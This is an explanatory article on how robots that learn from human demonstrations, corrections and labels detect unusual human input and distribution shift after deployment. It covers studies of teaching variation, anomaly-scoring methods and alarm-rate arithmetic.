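# Detecting unusual human input and learning after deployment in robots

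## What robots learn from people and what can change after deployment

In robot learning from people, a robot gets its behaviour from human examples and feedback, whereas older methods relied on rules that engineers wrote by hand. Someone guides the robot through a job, corrects it, tells it what things are called or picks the better of two attempts, and an algorithm turns this input into behaviour. Developers can collect only a sample of such input, from a limited number of people and places over a limited time. After deployment, when the robot starts work, it encounters people who teach, command and move in ways the sample did not contain. Sometimes these are the same people who provided the sample, but their habits have changed since.

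In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied a robot arm that moves cups from a shelf to a kitchen table. They let it consider three things a person might care about: efficient motion, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. A robot's hypothesis space is the set of goals it can consider. If the designers of a similar household arm never thought of laptops, the arm could weigh only efficiency and closeness to the table, even when residents taught and corrected it themselves.

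### What people give the arm

Human input means anything a person supplies that the robot learns from or acts on. The most complete kind is a demonstration, such as a resident holding the arm and guiding it from shelf to table. A physical correction is smaller, such as a resident pushing the arm because she dislikes the route it is taking with a cup. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) distinguishes a demonstration, which shows good behaviour independently of anything the robot did, from a correction, which improves on a particular flawed attempt. People also correct an arm without touching it, for example by moving a vase it was about to hit. According to *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), earlier correction methods use only the robot's displacement and so cannot account for this kind of correction.

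People also provide labels, which are the answers they attach to a situation. A label can be an object's name or a preference. To learn a preference, the arm shows two ways of setting down a cup and the resident picks one. People also give commands, using speech, a pointing finger or a joystick to tell the arm what to do now.

People also supply input without meaning to, by moving around the kitchen. *HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 10,563 robot demonstrations with a person present, groups these people by role. A collaborator shares a job with the robot, a coworker does a separate job in the same space, and a supervisor directs the robot. With a coworker nearby, for example, a robot arm reaching for the sink has to anticipate where that person's hand is going.

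One formula covers most of these inputs. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat whatever the person did as a choice c from a set of options C. Each option has a reward r(c), a score for how well the resulting robot behaviour serves what the person wants. The person then picks c with probability

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose the two ways of setting down a cup are worth 2 and 1 to the resident. With β = 1 she chooses the better one 73% of the time, with β = 3 she does so 95% of the time, and with β = 0 she might as well toss a coin. The robot runs the formula backwards: it sees the choice and works out which rewards would have made that choice likely.

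The set of options a person chooses from depends on the kind of input. A comparison has two explicit options. For a demonstration, the options are all the paths the resident could have guided the arm along. For a correction, they are all the pushes she could have given, and the robot translates each push into a new path by bending the old one as little as possible. Switching the arm off is also a choice, since she could have let it keep moving. Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot never observes these unspoken sets and may get them wrong. For example, if a resident guides every cup low because a stiff shoulder keeps her from reaching higher, an arm that assumes she could have chosen any path will infer that she likes cups low.

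### When an input is out-of-distribution

Training fits a model to recorded pairs of an input x, such as the camera images and the arm's joint positions, and an answer y, such as the motion the resident demonstrated. The result is a policy, a rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does. The pairs come from a distribution p(x, y), which describes how often each situation occurs and how often each answer goes with it. If the kitchen keeps producing pairs from that distribution, a well-built policy should mostly keep working. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data in use.

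Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, report that "out-of-distribution" (OOD) has no generally agreed definition, and they separate two ideas behind the term. The first is that the data in use, taken as a whole, come from a different distribution than the training data. The second concerns a particular model's domain of competence, meaning when and where its individual predictions deserve trust. An input can be OOD in one sense but not the other. A glass teapot that appeared in one demonstration out of 300 belongs to the training distribution, yet the arm may well fumble it, because the model can learn little from one example. A repainted wall makes the camera images differ from those in training, but it may have no effect on how the arm lifts a cup.

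The second idea matters more for a robot, so the working definition depends on the model and task. An input is OOD when it is so unlike the training data that the model's output becomes unreliable. Sinha and colleagues also consider how the error affects the whole robot. Their hypothetical delivery drone can safely miss an unfamiliar bird far away, but not a nearby tree.

A change that doesn't affect one model can sharply reduce another's success rate. A policy trained by Song and colleagues sorted waste successfully in 65% of trials with either the usual laboratory background or a nature-scene backdrop. In *DexRoam* (2026), a new background cut success at picking up a can of chips from 50% to 20% for a policy trained only on robot data, and from 90% to 55% for one whose training included human demonstrations. The robots and tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but a new background is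 clearly not OOD in itself. Unfamiliar commands can also reduce success. When *DexRoam* tested an instruction phrased in a way absent from the training data, success rates fell by a relative 24% and 6% even for two strategies that kept human data in the final stage of training.

Farid, Veer and Majumdar (2022), in *Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, train a policy with a guaranteed bound on its performance in environments like the training ones, then treat a violation of the bound as evidence that the environment has changed. Their detector needs only a handful of trials and ignores changes that don't affect performance, such as repainted walls. However, the robot has to do badly in some of those trials before the detector can flag a change, which is acceptable when failure does little harm, as with plastic cups.

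Much current work uses "out-of-distribution" (OOD) more narrowly, to describe the physical scene but not the person. In *F4R* (2026), the OOD cases for hanging a cup on a rack are relative positions of the cup and rack that no demonstration covered.

### Noise, mistakes, new intentions and lasting changes

A robot arm carrying a mug to a table may receive unexpected input from a resident when it is halfway there. Quite different events can cause this input, and they may produce much the same sensor readings.

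Her hand may shake, so one guided path runs a little high and the next a little low, but their average is close to what she meant. When Bobu and colleagues recorded a real person's imperfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot arm still identified the right goal, though with less certainty than after a flawless computer-generated demonstration. The sensible response to this kind of noise is to keep learning, give each input modest weight, and collect more.

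A mistake is a wrong answer that the person would take back on reflection, such as calling the mug a bowl when in a hurry. Averaging does not help if the arm hears the name only once, so it should check the label with the resident and discard it if they retract it. Researchers who simulate human teachers model noise and mistakes separately. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses one parameter, β, for random inconsistency and another, ε, for the probability that an answer flips by accident. It sets ε to 10% in one test condition and 20% in another.

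Under the choice formula with β = 1, noise alone makes a person pick the worse of two behaviours 45% of the time if their rewards differ by 0.2 (a hard question), but less than 1% of the time if they differ by 5 (an easy one). Accidental flips are equally common on both. A wrong answer is therefore more likely to be an accidental flip when the question is easy.

Now suppose a laptop appears on the table and the resident pushes every cup wide of it. Her pushes express a new intention. They won't average out like noise, because they all point away from the laptop, and if the arm treats them as mistakes, it discards its only evidence of what she wants. The arm needs to add the new intention to its hypothesis space, and probably needs to ask her about it first.

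Bobu and colleagues simulated a case of this kind, using a demonstration that kept the cup away from the person's body, a goal their robot arm could not represent. In this use, they call β situational confidence, an estimate of how well the robot's known goals explain what a person just did. After the demonstration, the arm's belief was spread roughly evenly over all its known goals, at the lowest values of β. The researchers concede that the robot can still mistake a missing goal for slight noise when a known goal fits the input fairly well, and that this problem gets worse as the hypothesis space gets richer.

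A person may push a robot's arm away from a laptop because the robot has the laptop's old position, not because it lacks a goal. In an example from *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a robot carrying coffee already accounts for distance to the laptop, but the laptop has moved since training, so the person pushes the arm away from the new spot. The remedy is to update the existing consideration with the laptop's new position.

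Finally, the people themselves may change, permanently or for a long time. A new resident might move in and want the cups in a different cupboard, or the first resident might injure her arm and spend six weeks guiding the robot with her other hand, in short, low strokes. These inputs may all be deliberate and correct, and they may serve goals the robot has always had, but the old data no longer matches the people now in the kitchen. The robot should give more weight to recent input without discarding the old habits, since injuries heal and the first resident still lives there. This takes some care because neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data.

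*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes changes that happen suddenly, happen in small steps, go back and forth for a period before taking hold, or bring back an old pattern. It separates these from one-off outliers, to which a model should not adapt. Occasionally the person announces the change, which makes the robot's task much easier. In *CarryOn* (2026), the user of a sandwich-making robot revises a dietary preference in one conversation and later asks only for a sandwich, so the robot has to apply the revised preference from memory.

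The arm cannot tell from a single push whether it is noise, a slip, a new intention or a lasting change. Repeated pushes help narrow this down, because noise varies from push to push and slips seldom recur in the same form, while new intentions and lasting changes both persist. To tell a new intention from a lasting change, the arm has to check whether any goal it already has would explain the pushes, and sometimes also who is pushing.

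### When the scene stays the same and the person does not

The distribution p(x, y) is the product of p(x), which describes how often each situation x occurs, and p(y | x), which describes how people respond in that situation. Either can change without the other.

An input shift, also called covariate shift or virtual drift, changes p(x). For example, the household buys dark blue mugs, or the autumn light comes in lower, but everyone still wants cups in the same place. A shift in human response changes p(y | x) and is usually called concept shift or real drift, or expert shift when the person is the robot's teacher. For example, the residents might send the blue mug to the left-hand cupboard 95 times in 100 during training but 20 times in 100 after the new arrival, even though the pictures of the mug on the counter have not changed.

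Many detectors look only at the robot's own observations. The one in *Adapting by Analogy* (2025) encodes the current observation as a list of numbers, measures its cosine similarity to the encodings of training observations (1 means they point in the same direction), and accepts the observation as ordinary if the score is above a threshold. If the blue mug scored 0.97 before the new resident moved in, it still scores 0.97 afterwards, so the arm carries it to the wrong cupboard without raising an alarm. Changing the threshold would not fix this, because the score does not depend on the person's answer.

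The limit applies well beyond this detector. Gama and colleagues note that real drift is not visible from the input data, and that methods for handling it typically rely on feedback about the model's predictions. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) likewise notes that without labels, only changes in the inputs can be considered. Sinha and colleagues say that the usual robotics tools, anomaly detection and estimates of a model's uncertainty, generally apply only to covariate shift.

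Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, compared two methods for deciding when a robot should ask for help, using a simulated arm that places a cup. Partway through deployment, they changed the simulated teacher's target location for the cup. With a standard method, which asks for help mainly when several copies of the policy predict different actions, the teacher's share of control stayed near 30%. With the researchers' own method, which checks the policy's predictions against the teacher's actual actions, that share rose at once from about 20% to about 60%. When they moved the arm's starting position instead, the two methods did about equally well.

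In a real kitchen both parts often change together. A camera-based detector may well raise an alarm when the new resident walks in, but it will be reacting to her jumper, so the alarm will carry no information about the cupboards. The alarm is still worth having, because a robot can perform worse when a person looks unfamiliar. Song and colleagues found that average success across six tasks fell from 75.8% to 65.0% when the person wore unfamiliar colours, and to 64.2% with people of unfamiliar build. Most of the loss came from clumsier handling of objects.

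The distinction is less clear for people who only work near the robot, because their movements are on camera. In their case, x is the scene so far and y is what the person does next. Song and colleagues also had two people share the waste-sorting table, though the training data had only shown one. The success rate stayed at 65%, and the robot avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts over space. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at the same time. Two collisions are limited evidence, but they suggest that the unfamiliar pattern of movement caused more trouble than the mere presence of a second person.

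To detect a change in how people respond, the robot arm has to compare what they do with what it predicted they would do in that scene. To detect a change in what its teachers want, it needs feedback, which it gets only when someone pushes it, speaks or makes a choice.

The arm must therefore detect the unusual input, whether it lies in the scene or in the person, and then decide whether and how to learn from it. *Learning After Model Deployment* (2025) describes a simple version, in which a model detects a new kind of object, a person names it, and the model learns it. Deciding whether and how to learn is much harder when a person pushes the arm away from a laptop. The arm might stop, ask, add a goal, or carry on and wait for more evidence. It has to make some of these choices while the cup is still in the air, but others can wait until someone retrains the model on data from the kitchen.

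## How people's teaching and behaviour vary in practice

A detector should flag input that departs from what people ordinarily do, so its designer needs to know how much people differ from one another and how much each person varies from week to week. Developers who teach their own robots learn little about this because they know what the algorithm needs. Studies with other participants are more informative, and they found a lot of variety even in simple tasks.

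### Naming 25 household objects

In *A Human-Centered View of Continual Learning*, Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues (2024) had 60 students teach a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm and a camera, to recognise household objects. Each student taught it five objects per session in five sessions of 20 to 30 minutes, spread over 25 days on average. They put each object on a table, typed any name they liked into a tablet and saved as many pictures as they wanted. To test the robot, they typed a name and checked whether it pointed at the right object.

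The students came up with 18 different names for a jar of honey, 15 for a red cup and 5 for a banana. At least 80% of them agreed on a name for only 6 of the 25 objects. Sixteen students gave the same name to two or more objects. Several, for example, called a green cup, a red cup and a mug "cup" in successive sessions. Thirteen gave one object more than one name, such as "milk box" and "milk pouch" for the same carton. A few typed Chinese or German words, and one called the glue "Tom". In a later session, a student who had forgotten what "Tom" referred to asked the robot to find it, and the robot pointed at the glue.

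Only 30% of the students used the most common name for the red cup, so a detector that accepted only that name would flag the other 70%. Comparing each person's names with the ones they used earlier makes more sense, but it would still sometimes flag the 13 students who used several names for one object. Any method that filters out bad labels has to accept most of this variation.

The students' teaching habits varied as much as their vocabulary. They saved four or five pictures per object on average, with a standard deviation almost as large as the average. In a third of the sessions, they started more than one round of teaching, although the experimenter had shown them only one. More than half of the students (33) retaught an object that the robot had just got wrong, but only 11 went back to an object from an earlier session. The robot's mistakes therefore affect the data it receives, and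 a sudden run of pictures of one mug may only mean that the robot failed to find it.

Ayub and colleagues compared three learning models, testing each with 20 students. Fine-tuning trains a neural network only on the current session's objects. Centroid-based concept learning (CBCL) stores a few average image descriptions for each name and matches a new object to the nearest ones. Joint training keeps every picture and retrains on all of them each time. The table gives the percentage of tested objects that the robot found, with the standard deviation across students in brackets.

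| Session | Fine-tuning | CBCL | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 (18) | 53 (19) | 59 (18) |
| 2 | 29 (13) | 54 (16) | 61 (20) |
| 3 | 22 (13) | 54 (15) | 48 (19) |
| 4 | 24 (13) | 53 (20) | 46 (19) |
| 5 | 26 (14) | 55 (19) | 51 (20) |

Fine-tuning's performance drops after the first session because the network forgets earlier objects. The spread within each column matters more here. In the fifth session with CBCL, the robot found 36% of objects for a student one standard deviation below the average and 74% for a student one standard deviation above it, although both students used the same algorithm and mostly the same objects.

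Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues (2023) report on the same 60 students in *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction*. They note that CBCL and joint training score above 90% on fixed datasets or when experimenters do the teaching. If a developer saw 90% in the laboratory and set an alarm to go off below 80%, it would go off for most of these students.

The students also chose what to test, so teaching does not explain the whole spread in scores. Some students with the fine-tuned robot tested mostly new objects, which raised its score. Calling three different objects "cup" also raised it, because that name came up again in the network's later sessions.

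About a third of the students had programmed robots before, and this made no detectable difference to accuracy (p = 0.58). *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* (Ayub, Mehta and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of the first 40 students, had found that experienced students saved more pictures per object, 6.1 against 3.9. With 20 more students, that difference was no longer significant overall, but it remained among the students whose robot kept forgetting. By the fifth session, the experienced students in that group saved 11.5 pictures per object and the others 3.1. The experienced students were probably trying to make up for a failing robot, but the extra pictures didn't noticeably help. Asking new users whether they have programmed a robot would therefore be of very little use to a detector.

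### Corrections depend on how good the robot is

In the interviews afterwards, one student said the robot had trouble remembering objects but couldn't tell whether the fault lay with the robot or with the teaching. People who correct a moving arm face a similar uncertainty, since they have to guess where it is heading. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested three assumptions that algorithms make when they learn from corrections:

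- People correct a robot only when it is about to make a mistake.
- People can tell whether a correction is necessary.
- People trade off precision against physical effort.

Sixty people each supervised a robot arm as it put 64 coloured shapes into holes, and they could push it whenever they saw fit. Half of them supervised a competent robot, which headed for the right hole in 75% of trials, and the other half a weak one, which did so in 25%. For each person, the arm moved in one of three styles: an efficient path, which was the shortest; a legible path, which exaggerated the motion so that an observer could guess the goal early; or an illegible path, which started towards the wrong place. This made six conditions with ten people in each. The researchers told everyone that the robot was learning from their corrections, but it followed a script.

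People corrected the robot earlier when it had a good record. On legible paths, they stopped the competent robot with 16% of its path left and the weak one with 4% left. On efficient paths, the figures were 14% and 5%. The competent robot had also strayed less from the right goal when they stepped in. People therefore tolerated more error from the robot that often failed, which counts against the assumption that a fixed amount of error triggers a push.

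People were generally good at judging whether a correction was necessary, but their errors differed between the two robots. They left 11.3% of the weak robot's impending failures uncorrected, compared with 2.8% of the competent robot's. They also corrected 9.8% of the competent robot's impending successes, compared with 2.0% of the weak robot's. Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite because they expected people to trust a good robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and give a weak one the benefit of the doubt. Legible motion made no detectable difference to these error rates.

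The error rates matter for any robot that treats silence as approval. In 64 trials, the weak robot was heading for failure in 48, and people didn't correct about 5 of these. It was heading for success in the other 16, and people almost always left those alone. Roughly 5 of the 21 uncorrected trials, or a quarter, were therefore failures. The same calculation gives about 1% for the competent robot. Wang and colleagues report the share of failures among uncorrected trials as 4.1% for the weak robot and 7.1% for the competent one, and they advise particular caution about silence from people who supervise a competent robot. Those figures don't fit the study's own error rates, which suggest more caution about silence when the robot is weak.

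The assumption about effort had the most support, though that support was weak. In every condition, corrections that took more physical effort tended to be slightly more precise. This tendency was less pronounced when a weak robot moved legibly than when it moved efficiently, so a hard push does not reliably indicate a careful correction.

Each condition had only ten people. The analyses of timing and effort also make the results look more certain than they are, because they treat about 1,950 corrections as independent although each person gave dozens of them. The script may have affected people's behaviour, since the weak robot never improved however well they corrected it. But people missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second, which suggests they did not simply give up.

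Residents' corrections to the kitchen arm can therefore change even when their wishes have not. Suppose a software update makes a clumsy arm much better. If the difference between Wang and colleagues' two groups also holds within one person, a resident will push the arm earlier than she used to and interrupt more of its good moves. A detector that only compares her pushes with last month's would attribute the change to her rather than to the robot, so it also needs a record of the arm's recent performance.

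### Unfamiliar clothes and bodies

People also differ in appearance. In tests by Song and colleagues, a robot's success rate fell by about 11 percentage points with people who had unfamiliar clothes or builds. The robot ran on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. Each of the six tasks had 20 trials per condition, so the drop means 13 or 14 fewer successes in 120 trials. If the trials were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

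In the clothing test, the usual person did ten trials in each of two colours that were absent from the training data for that task. In the body test, two people who were not in the training data did ten trials each. Only three people took part in total, which is a very small sample, though their weights ranged widely (57, 77 and 120 kg).

The losses varied by skill. The robot still gave way to a person's arm and kept time with a partner about as well as before. The main loss was in two tasks where a person points at one of four donuts or one of four containers. The robot failed to follow the gesture more often when the person's body was unfamiliar. Faces probably had little to do with this, because when Song and colleagues retrained the model on videos with blurred faces, its success on each task changed by at most one trial in 20. The model seems to rely on posture and arm movement, which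 differ between a slim person and a heavy one. A robot arm in a kitchen could reasonably ignore a guest's new jumper but check which cup the guest is pointing at.

These losses may be small partly because of how Song and colleagues collected the data. They changed the colour of people's clothes between recordings and used several people of different builds. They also varied how long a person waited before pointing, up to 30 seconds. In an early version, the person pointed immediately, and the trained robot started to move before it had seen any gesture. With varied waits in the training data, it waited steadily for gestures that came as much as four minutes late. The range of human behaviour a robot can handle therefore depends partly on what its developers chose to vary, so a detector for one robot may be wrong for another in the same kitchen.

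### From laboratory sessions to whole days

All these results come from laboratories or purpose-built workspaces. The students in the naming study were 18 to 37 years old and had no task other than teaching. Song and colleagues used about ten employees trained to follow a set procedure. A resident teaching a robot at home may be tired, in a hurry or expecting guests.

In *COOPERA*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied assistance over longer periods, mostly in simulation. A language model plays a resident with a personality and habits, who chooses something to do every hour from 9 am to 9 pm. A simulated robot has to work out how to help, and the resident gives it feedback at the end of each day. Six real people also recorded their intentions over five days so the researchers could test the robot on real routines.

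Ma and colleagues write that real people's behaviour varies more than that of simulated residents, because of temporary factors such as plans, mood and weather. This is only indirect evidence that people vary more over whole days than in short laboratory sessions. The extra variation didn't reduce the robot's success rate much. Across four test settings, the rate ranged from 0.32 to 0.50 with the real routines and from 0.34 to 0.51 with simulated residents.

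Another result from the same work is more relevant to moving a robot from the laboratory to a home. What the robot had learned carried over better to a new home than to a new person. After working with one simulated resident in four homes, its success in a fifth home was 0.47, against 0.27 without that experience. After working with three residents, its success with a fourth was 0.34, against 0.26 without it. If real people are like this, a developer who tests a robot in ten kitchens with the same two colleagues will learn less about its future users than they might expect from the number of kitchens.

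Short sessions still probably understate ordinary variation, since they leave out most of what changes a person's behaviour from one day to the next. Setting a detector's threshold from such sessions would therefore raise its false alarm rate, the share of ordinary inputs that it wrongly flags. Suppose the kitchen arm's developers measure how high people push it in the laboratory, find a bell-shaped distribution, and flag any push more than 1.96 standard deviations from the average. The false alarm rate in the laboratory is 5%. If pushes at home have the same average but spread one and a half times as widely, the rate rises to 19%, and the residents will probably stop taking the alarms seriously. The developers can use laboratory data to choose what to measure, but they should set the threshold with data from the home.

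### Noise to remove or messages to interpret

Researchers disagree about what a robot should do with this variation. Wang and colleagues want learning algorithms to identify influences such as the robot's competence and factor them out, leaving the information about the task. Their experiment supports this approach, because people's corrections depended on how well the robot had done in the last ten trials, which has no bearing on the right hole for a red square. An algorithm that treated every difference in timing as a clue about the goal would learn things that aren't true. Ayub and colleagues point out that developers of general-purpose models take a similar view of names and usually treat differences between people as labelling bias. That is reasonable for a model that has to serve everyone.

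Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, argue that variation in teaching is better understood as a sign of how the teacher pictures the robot's learning. They cite earlier research in which people used rewards and punishments to communicate what they wanted, while the algorithms treated these signals as scores to maximise. On this view, a robot that averages out the variation loses part of what the teacher is communicating.

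Hilpert and colleagues studied how people would teach robots if nothing constrained them. They showed 34 people online videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning: a cleaning robot crossing a room, and an arm learning to push a box of medication across a table. After each video, the participants wrote how they would help the robot, giving 204 answers in total.

The researchers sorted these answers into a framework called TOSS, for triggers, objectives, signals and strategies. One participant, for example, would encourage shorter and more precise movements because the arm sometimes lurched sideways. The lurch is the trigger, precision is the objective, the advice is the signal, and coaching the robot as it works is the strategy. Other participants wanted to rebuild the robot with a new sensor or a better gripper, or to make the task easier by removing some of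 the vases in the room. A robot that accepts only pushes would receive none of these suggestions. Some participants held back so that the robot could practise, and others because they thought it had mastered the job.

None of the 34 people taught a robot, and what they say they would do may differ from what they would do with a real one. Hilpert and colleagues justify the lack of interaction by arguing that live teachers adapt to the robot's faults, which hides how they would naturally teach. That is a fair reason, but a robot in a kitchen will be taught by people who have already adapted to it. The researchers call for follow-up studies with a robot that learns live. One investigator did most of the sorting, though senior colleagues reviewed it and a workshop of 26 people checked the framework.

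The disagreement is partly about which kind of variation is meant. The name "Tom" is useless to everyone else's robot, but the robot of the student who chose it has to know what it means. A robot can learn something from an early push about what a resident expects of the arm, but rather little about where the cup should go. In both cases the robot can make sense of the input only if it knows who is teaching and how well the robot itself has been performing. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Hilpert and colleagues trained a robot on people's input, so their studies cannot show whether filtering or interpreting leads to better learning. Until someone compares the two, it seems wiser for a robot to set unusual input aside than to delete it, because input that looks like noise at first may make sense once the resident has repeated it a few times.

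## Scoring how unfamiliar a command or control signal is

Before a robot can set aside an unusual input, it has to measure how unusual the input is. Most detectors turn the input into a list of numbers, called features, compute a score that rises as the features differ more from the training data, and flag the input when the score passes a threshold. The features can be raw measurements, such as the force and direction of a push, or the internal activity of a neural network as it processes an image or a sentence.

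Developers usually choose the threshold by scoring ordinary inputs that they kept out of training and picking a value that nearly all the scores fall below. If 95% fall below it, the false alarm rate will be about 5%, provided that ordinary input doesn't change. This method requires no examples of unusual input, which developers seldom have, but it gives no estimate of how many unusual inputs the detector will miss.

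### Distance from the training data

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the training average, relative to how much the training data vary in that direction. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a comparison of eight detectors, compute it as

score = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here x is the input's features and μ is their average in the training data. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable when there is too little data to estimate Σ well.

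Suppose a resident steers the kitchen arm with a joystick. Her forward speed averages 10 cm/s with a standard deviation of 2 cm/s, her sideways speed averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1 cm/s, and the two are unrelated. One command moves the arm straight forward at 14 cm/s, and a second moves it forward at 10 cm/s and sideways at 4 cm/s. Both are 4 cm/s away from her average, but the first scores 4²/2² = 4 and the second scores 4²/1² = 16 (ignoring λ). If her speeds follow a bell curve, 95% of her ordinary commands score below 6, so a threshold of 6 flags only the second command.

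The score works badly when the data don't form a single cluster. If half of the cups go to a cupboard on the left and half to one on the right, the average command points at the wall between them, so a command to drive a cup into the wall gets the lowest possible unfamiliarity score. Developers can avoid this by computing a separate average for each cupboard and scoring each command against the nearest one.

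A long feature list can also hide an unusual value. With 1,000 independent features, an ordinary input scores about 1,000, give or take 45. One feature that is five standard deviations off adds only 25, too little to stand out from that variation. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) reports this pattern in image features, where 120 directions separated familiar from unfamiliar images and the rest mostly obscured the difference. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that the overall magnitude of the feature values also distorted the score.

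A nearest-neighbour score compares a new input with individual training examples instead of their average. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every feature list to length 1 and measures the distance from the new input to its k-th closest training example. This makes no assumption about the shape of the data, so the method can handle two cupboards. But the scaling discards strength, so if the features were the forces in a push, a shove five times as hard as usual in the usual direction would look ordinary. A few accidental commands in the training data can also make later accidents look familiar, especially if k is small.

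Both distances depend on the features the network has learned. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random unusual input above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training had not required the classifier to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped, and no distance measure could have separated them well.

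In other tests, Li and colleagues raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the most informative features. But they needed unusual images to identify those features, and the best features for one kind of unusual image made detection worse for others.

### Disagreement, reconstruction and trained discriminators

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same task with different samples of the training data. The disagreement score is the average squared distance between each model's prediction and the mean prediction. If three policies for the arm output sideways speeds of 1, 2 and 3 cm/s, the score is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67, and if all three output 2 cm/s, it is zero.

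The copies can also give the same wrong answer. Li and colleagues point out that more training data makes the copies more alike, even on inputs unlike that data, so this score can get worse as the robot gains experience. The score also doesn't detect changes in what the teacher wants, as Zhao and colleagues' cup-placing experiment showed. Ensembles take a lot of computation to run, which is one reason *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) left them out of its comparison of failure detectors for robots.

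A reconstruction score uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then tries to rebuild it. The score is the squared difference between the input and its rebuilt version. A network trained only on ordinary input should rebuild unusual input badly and so give it a high score, but sometimes the network rebuilds unusual input very well. Suppose the upward force in a resident's pushes is always half the forward force, as in (10, 5) or (12, 6). A simple autoencoder could keep only the forward force and halve it to rebuild the upward force. It would then rebuild a violent push of (100, 50) perfectly and give it a score of zero. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) describes failures of this kind far outside the range of the training data, and warns that autoencoders can miss obvious anomalies.

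The last option is to train a discriminator, a classifier that separates ordinary inputs from unusual ones. This approach is direct, but it needs unusual examples that resemble the ones that will appear later. Li and colleagues trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as the ordinary classes and cups and skyscrapers as the unusual ones. It then recognised bottles and cans as unusual, but did poorly with hamsters and mice, which are closer to the ordinary classes.

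Mittag and colleagues tested several of these scores on a simulated lunar lander, using 30 normal flights to fit the detectors and 20 flights for each of nine kinds of fault. The average AUROC was 0.65 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.71 for an autoencoder and 0.72 for ensemble disagreement. The kind of fault mattered more than the choice among these three. The best detector reached 0.999 when noise was added to the sensor readings, but only 0.70 when readings arrived late, because each late reading was ordinary in itself. The tests involved no people, but people do something similar when they give an ordinary command at the wrong moment, such as "open the gripper" when the arm is holding a cup over the floor and the cup will break if dropped.

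### How many alarms are right

Suppose the kitchen arm receives 1,000 inputs a day, of which 10 are truly unusual, and its detector catches 80% of these with a false alarm rate of 5%. It correctly flags 8 unusual inputs and wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 ordinary ones, so about one in seven of its 58 daily alarms is correct. Over a 16-hour day, there would be a false alarm about every 20 minutes.

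In general, if a share p of inputs is unusual, the detector catches a share c of those, and f is the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·f).

AUROC does not depend on p, so a detector can have a high AUROC even if most of its alarms are false. If the scores of ordinary and unusual inputs both follow bell curves with the same spread, the detector in this example has an AUROC of about 0.96. A stricter threshold that lowered the false alarm rate to 1% would reduce the alarms to about 16 a day, of which 6 would be right, but the detector would then miss more than four of the ten unusual inputs instead of two.

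The best threshold depends on how the arm responds to an alarm. Slowing down for a second 50 times a day might be tolerable, but stopping to ask a question 50 times would not be. The arm could also wait for several suspicious inputs before reacting, which reduces false alarms but delays the response.

### Joystick commands

People with disabilities who use a wheelchair-mounted robot arm often control it with a joystick. In shared autonomy, the robot works out what the user wants and blends its own motion with the user's commands. This goes wrong if the user wants something the robot has never helped with. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) introduced SARI, a method that uses a trained discriminator to decide how much to help. *Learning to Share Autonomy from Repeated Human-Robot Interaction* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey) later analysed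 SARI in more detail.

SARI first compresses the user's recent commands into a guess about the task. It leaves the robot's own movements out of this step, because otherwise the robot could take its own motion towards the fridge as evidence that the user wants the fridge. A policy then suggests the motion that the user made at this point in similar past tasks. Finally, the discriminator looks at the arm's current position and the latest command and outputs a weight w between 0 and 1. The arm moves according to

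motion = w · (robot's suggestion) + (1 − w) · (user's command).

If the robot suggests 10 cm/s forward and the user commands 4 cm/s to the left, a weight of 0.8 on the robot's suggestion moves the arm 8 cm/s forward and 0.8 cm/s to the left. With a weight of 0.1, the arm moves 1 cm/s forward and 3.6 cm/s to the left, so it mostly follows the user.

The discriminator trains on the user's past motions as ordinary examples and distorted copies of them as unusual ones. These copies are easy to produce, but the distortions are only a guess at what a new task looks like. SARI adds the new motions to its data after each use and retrains between uses.

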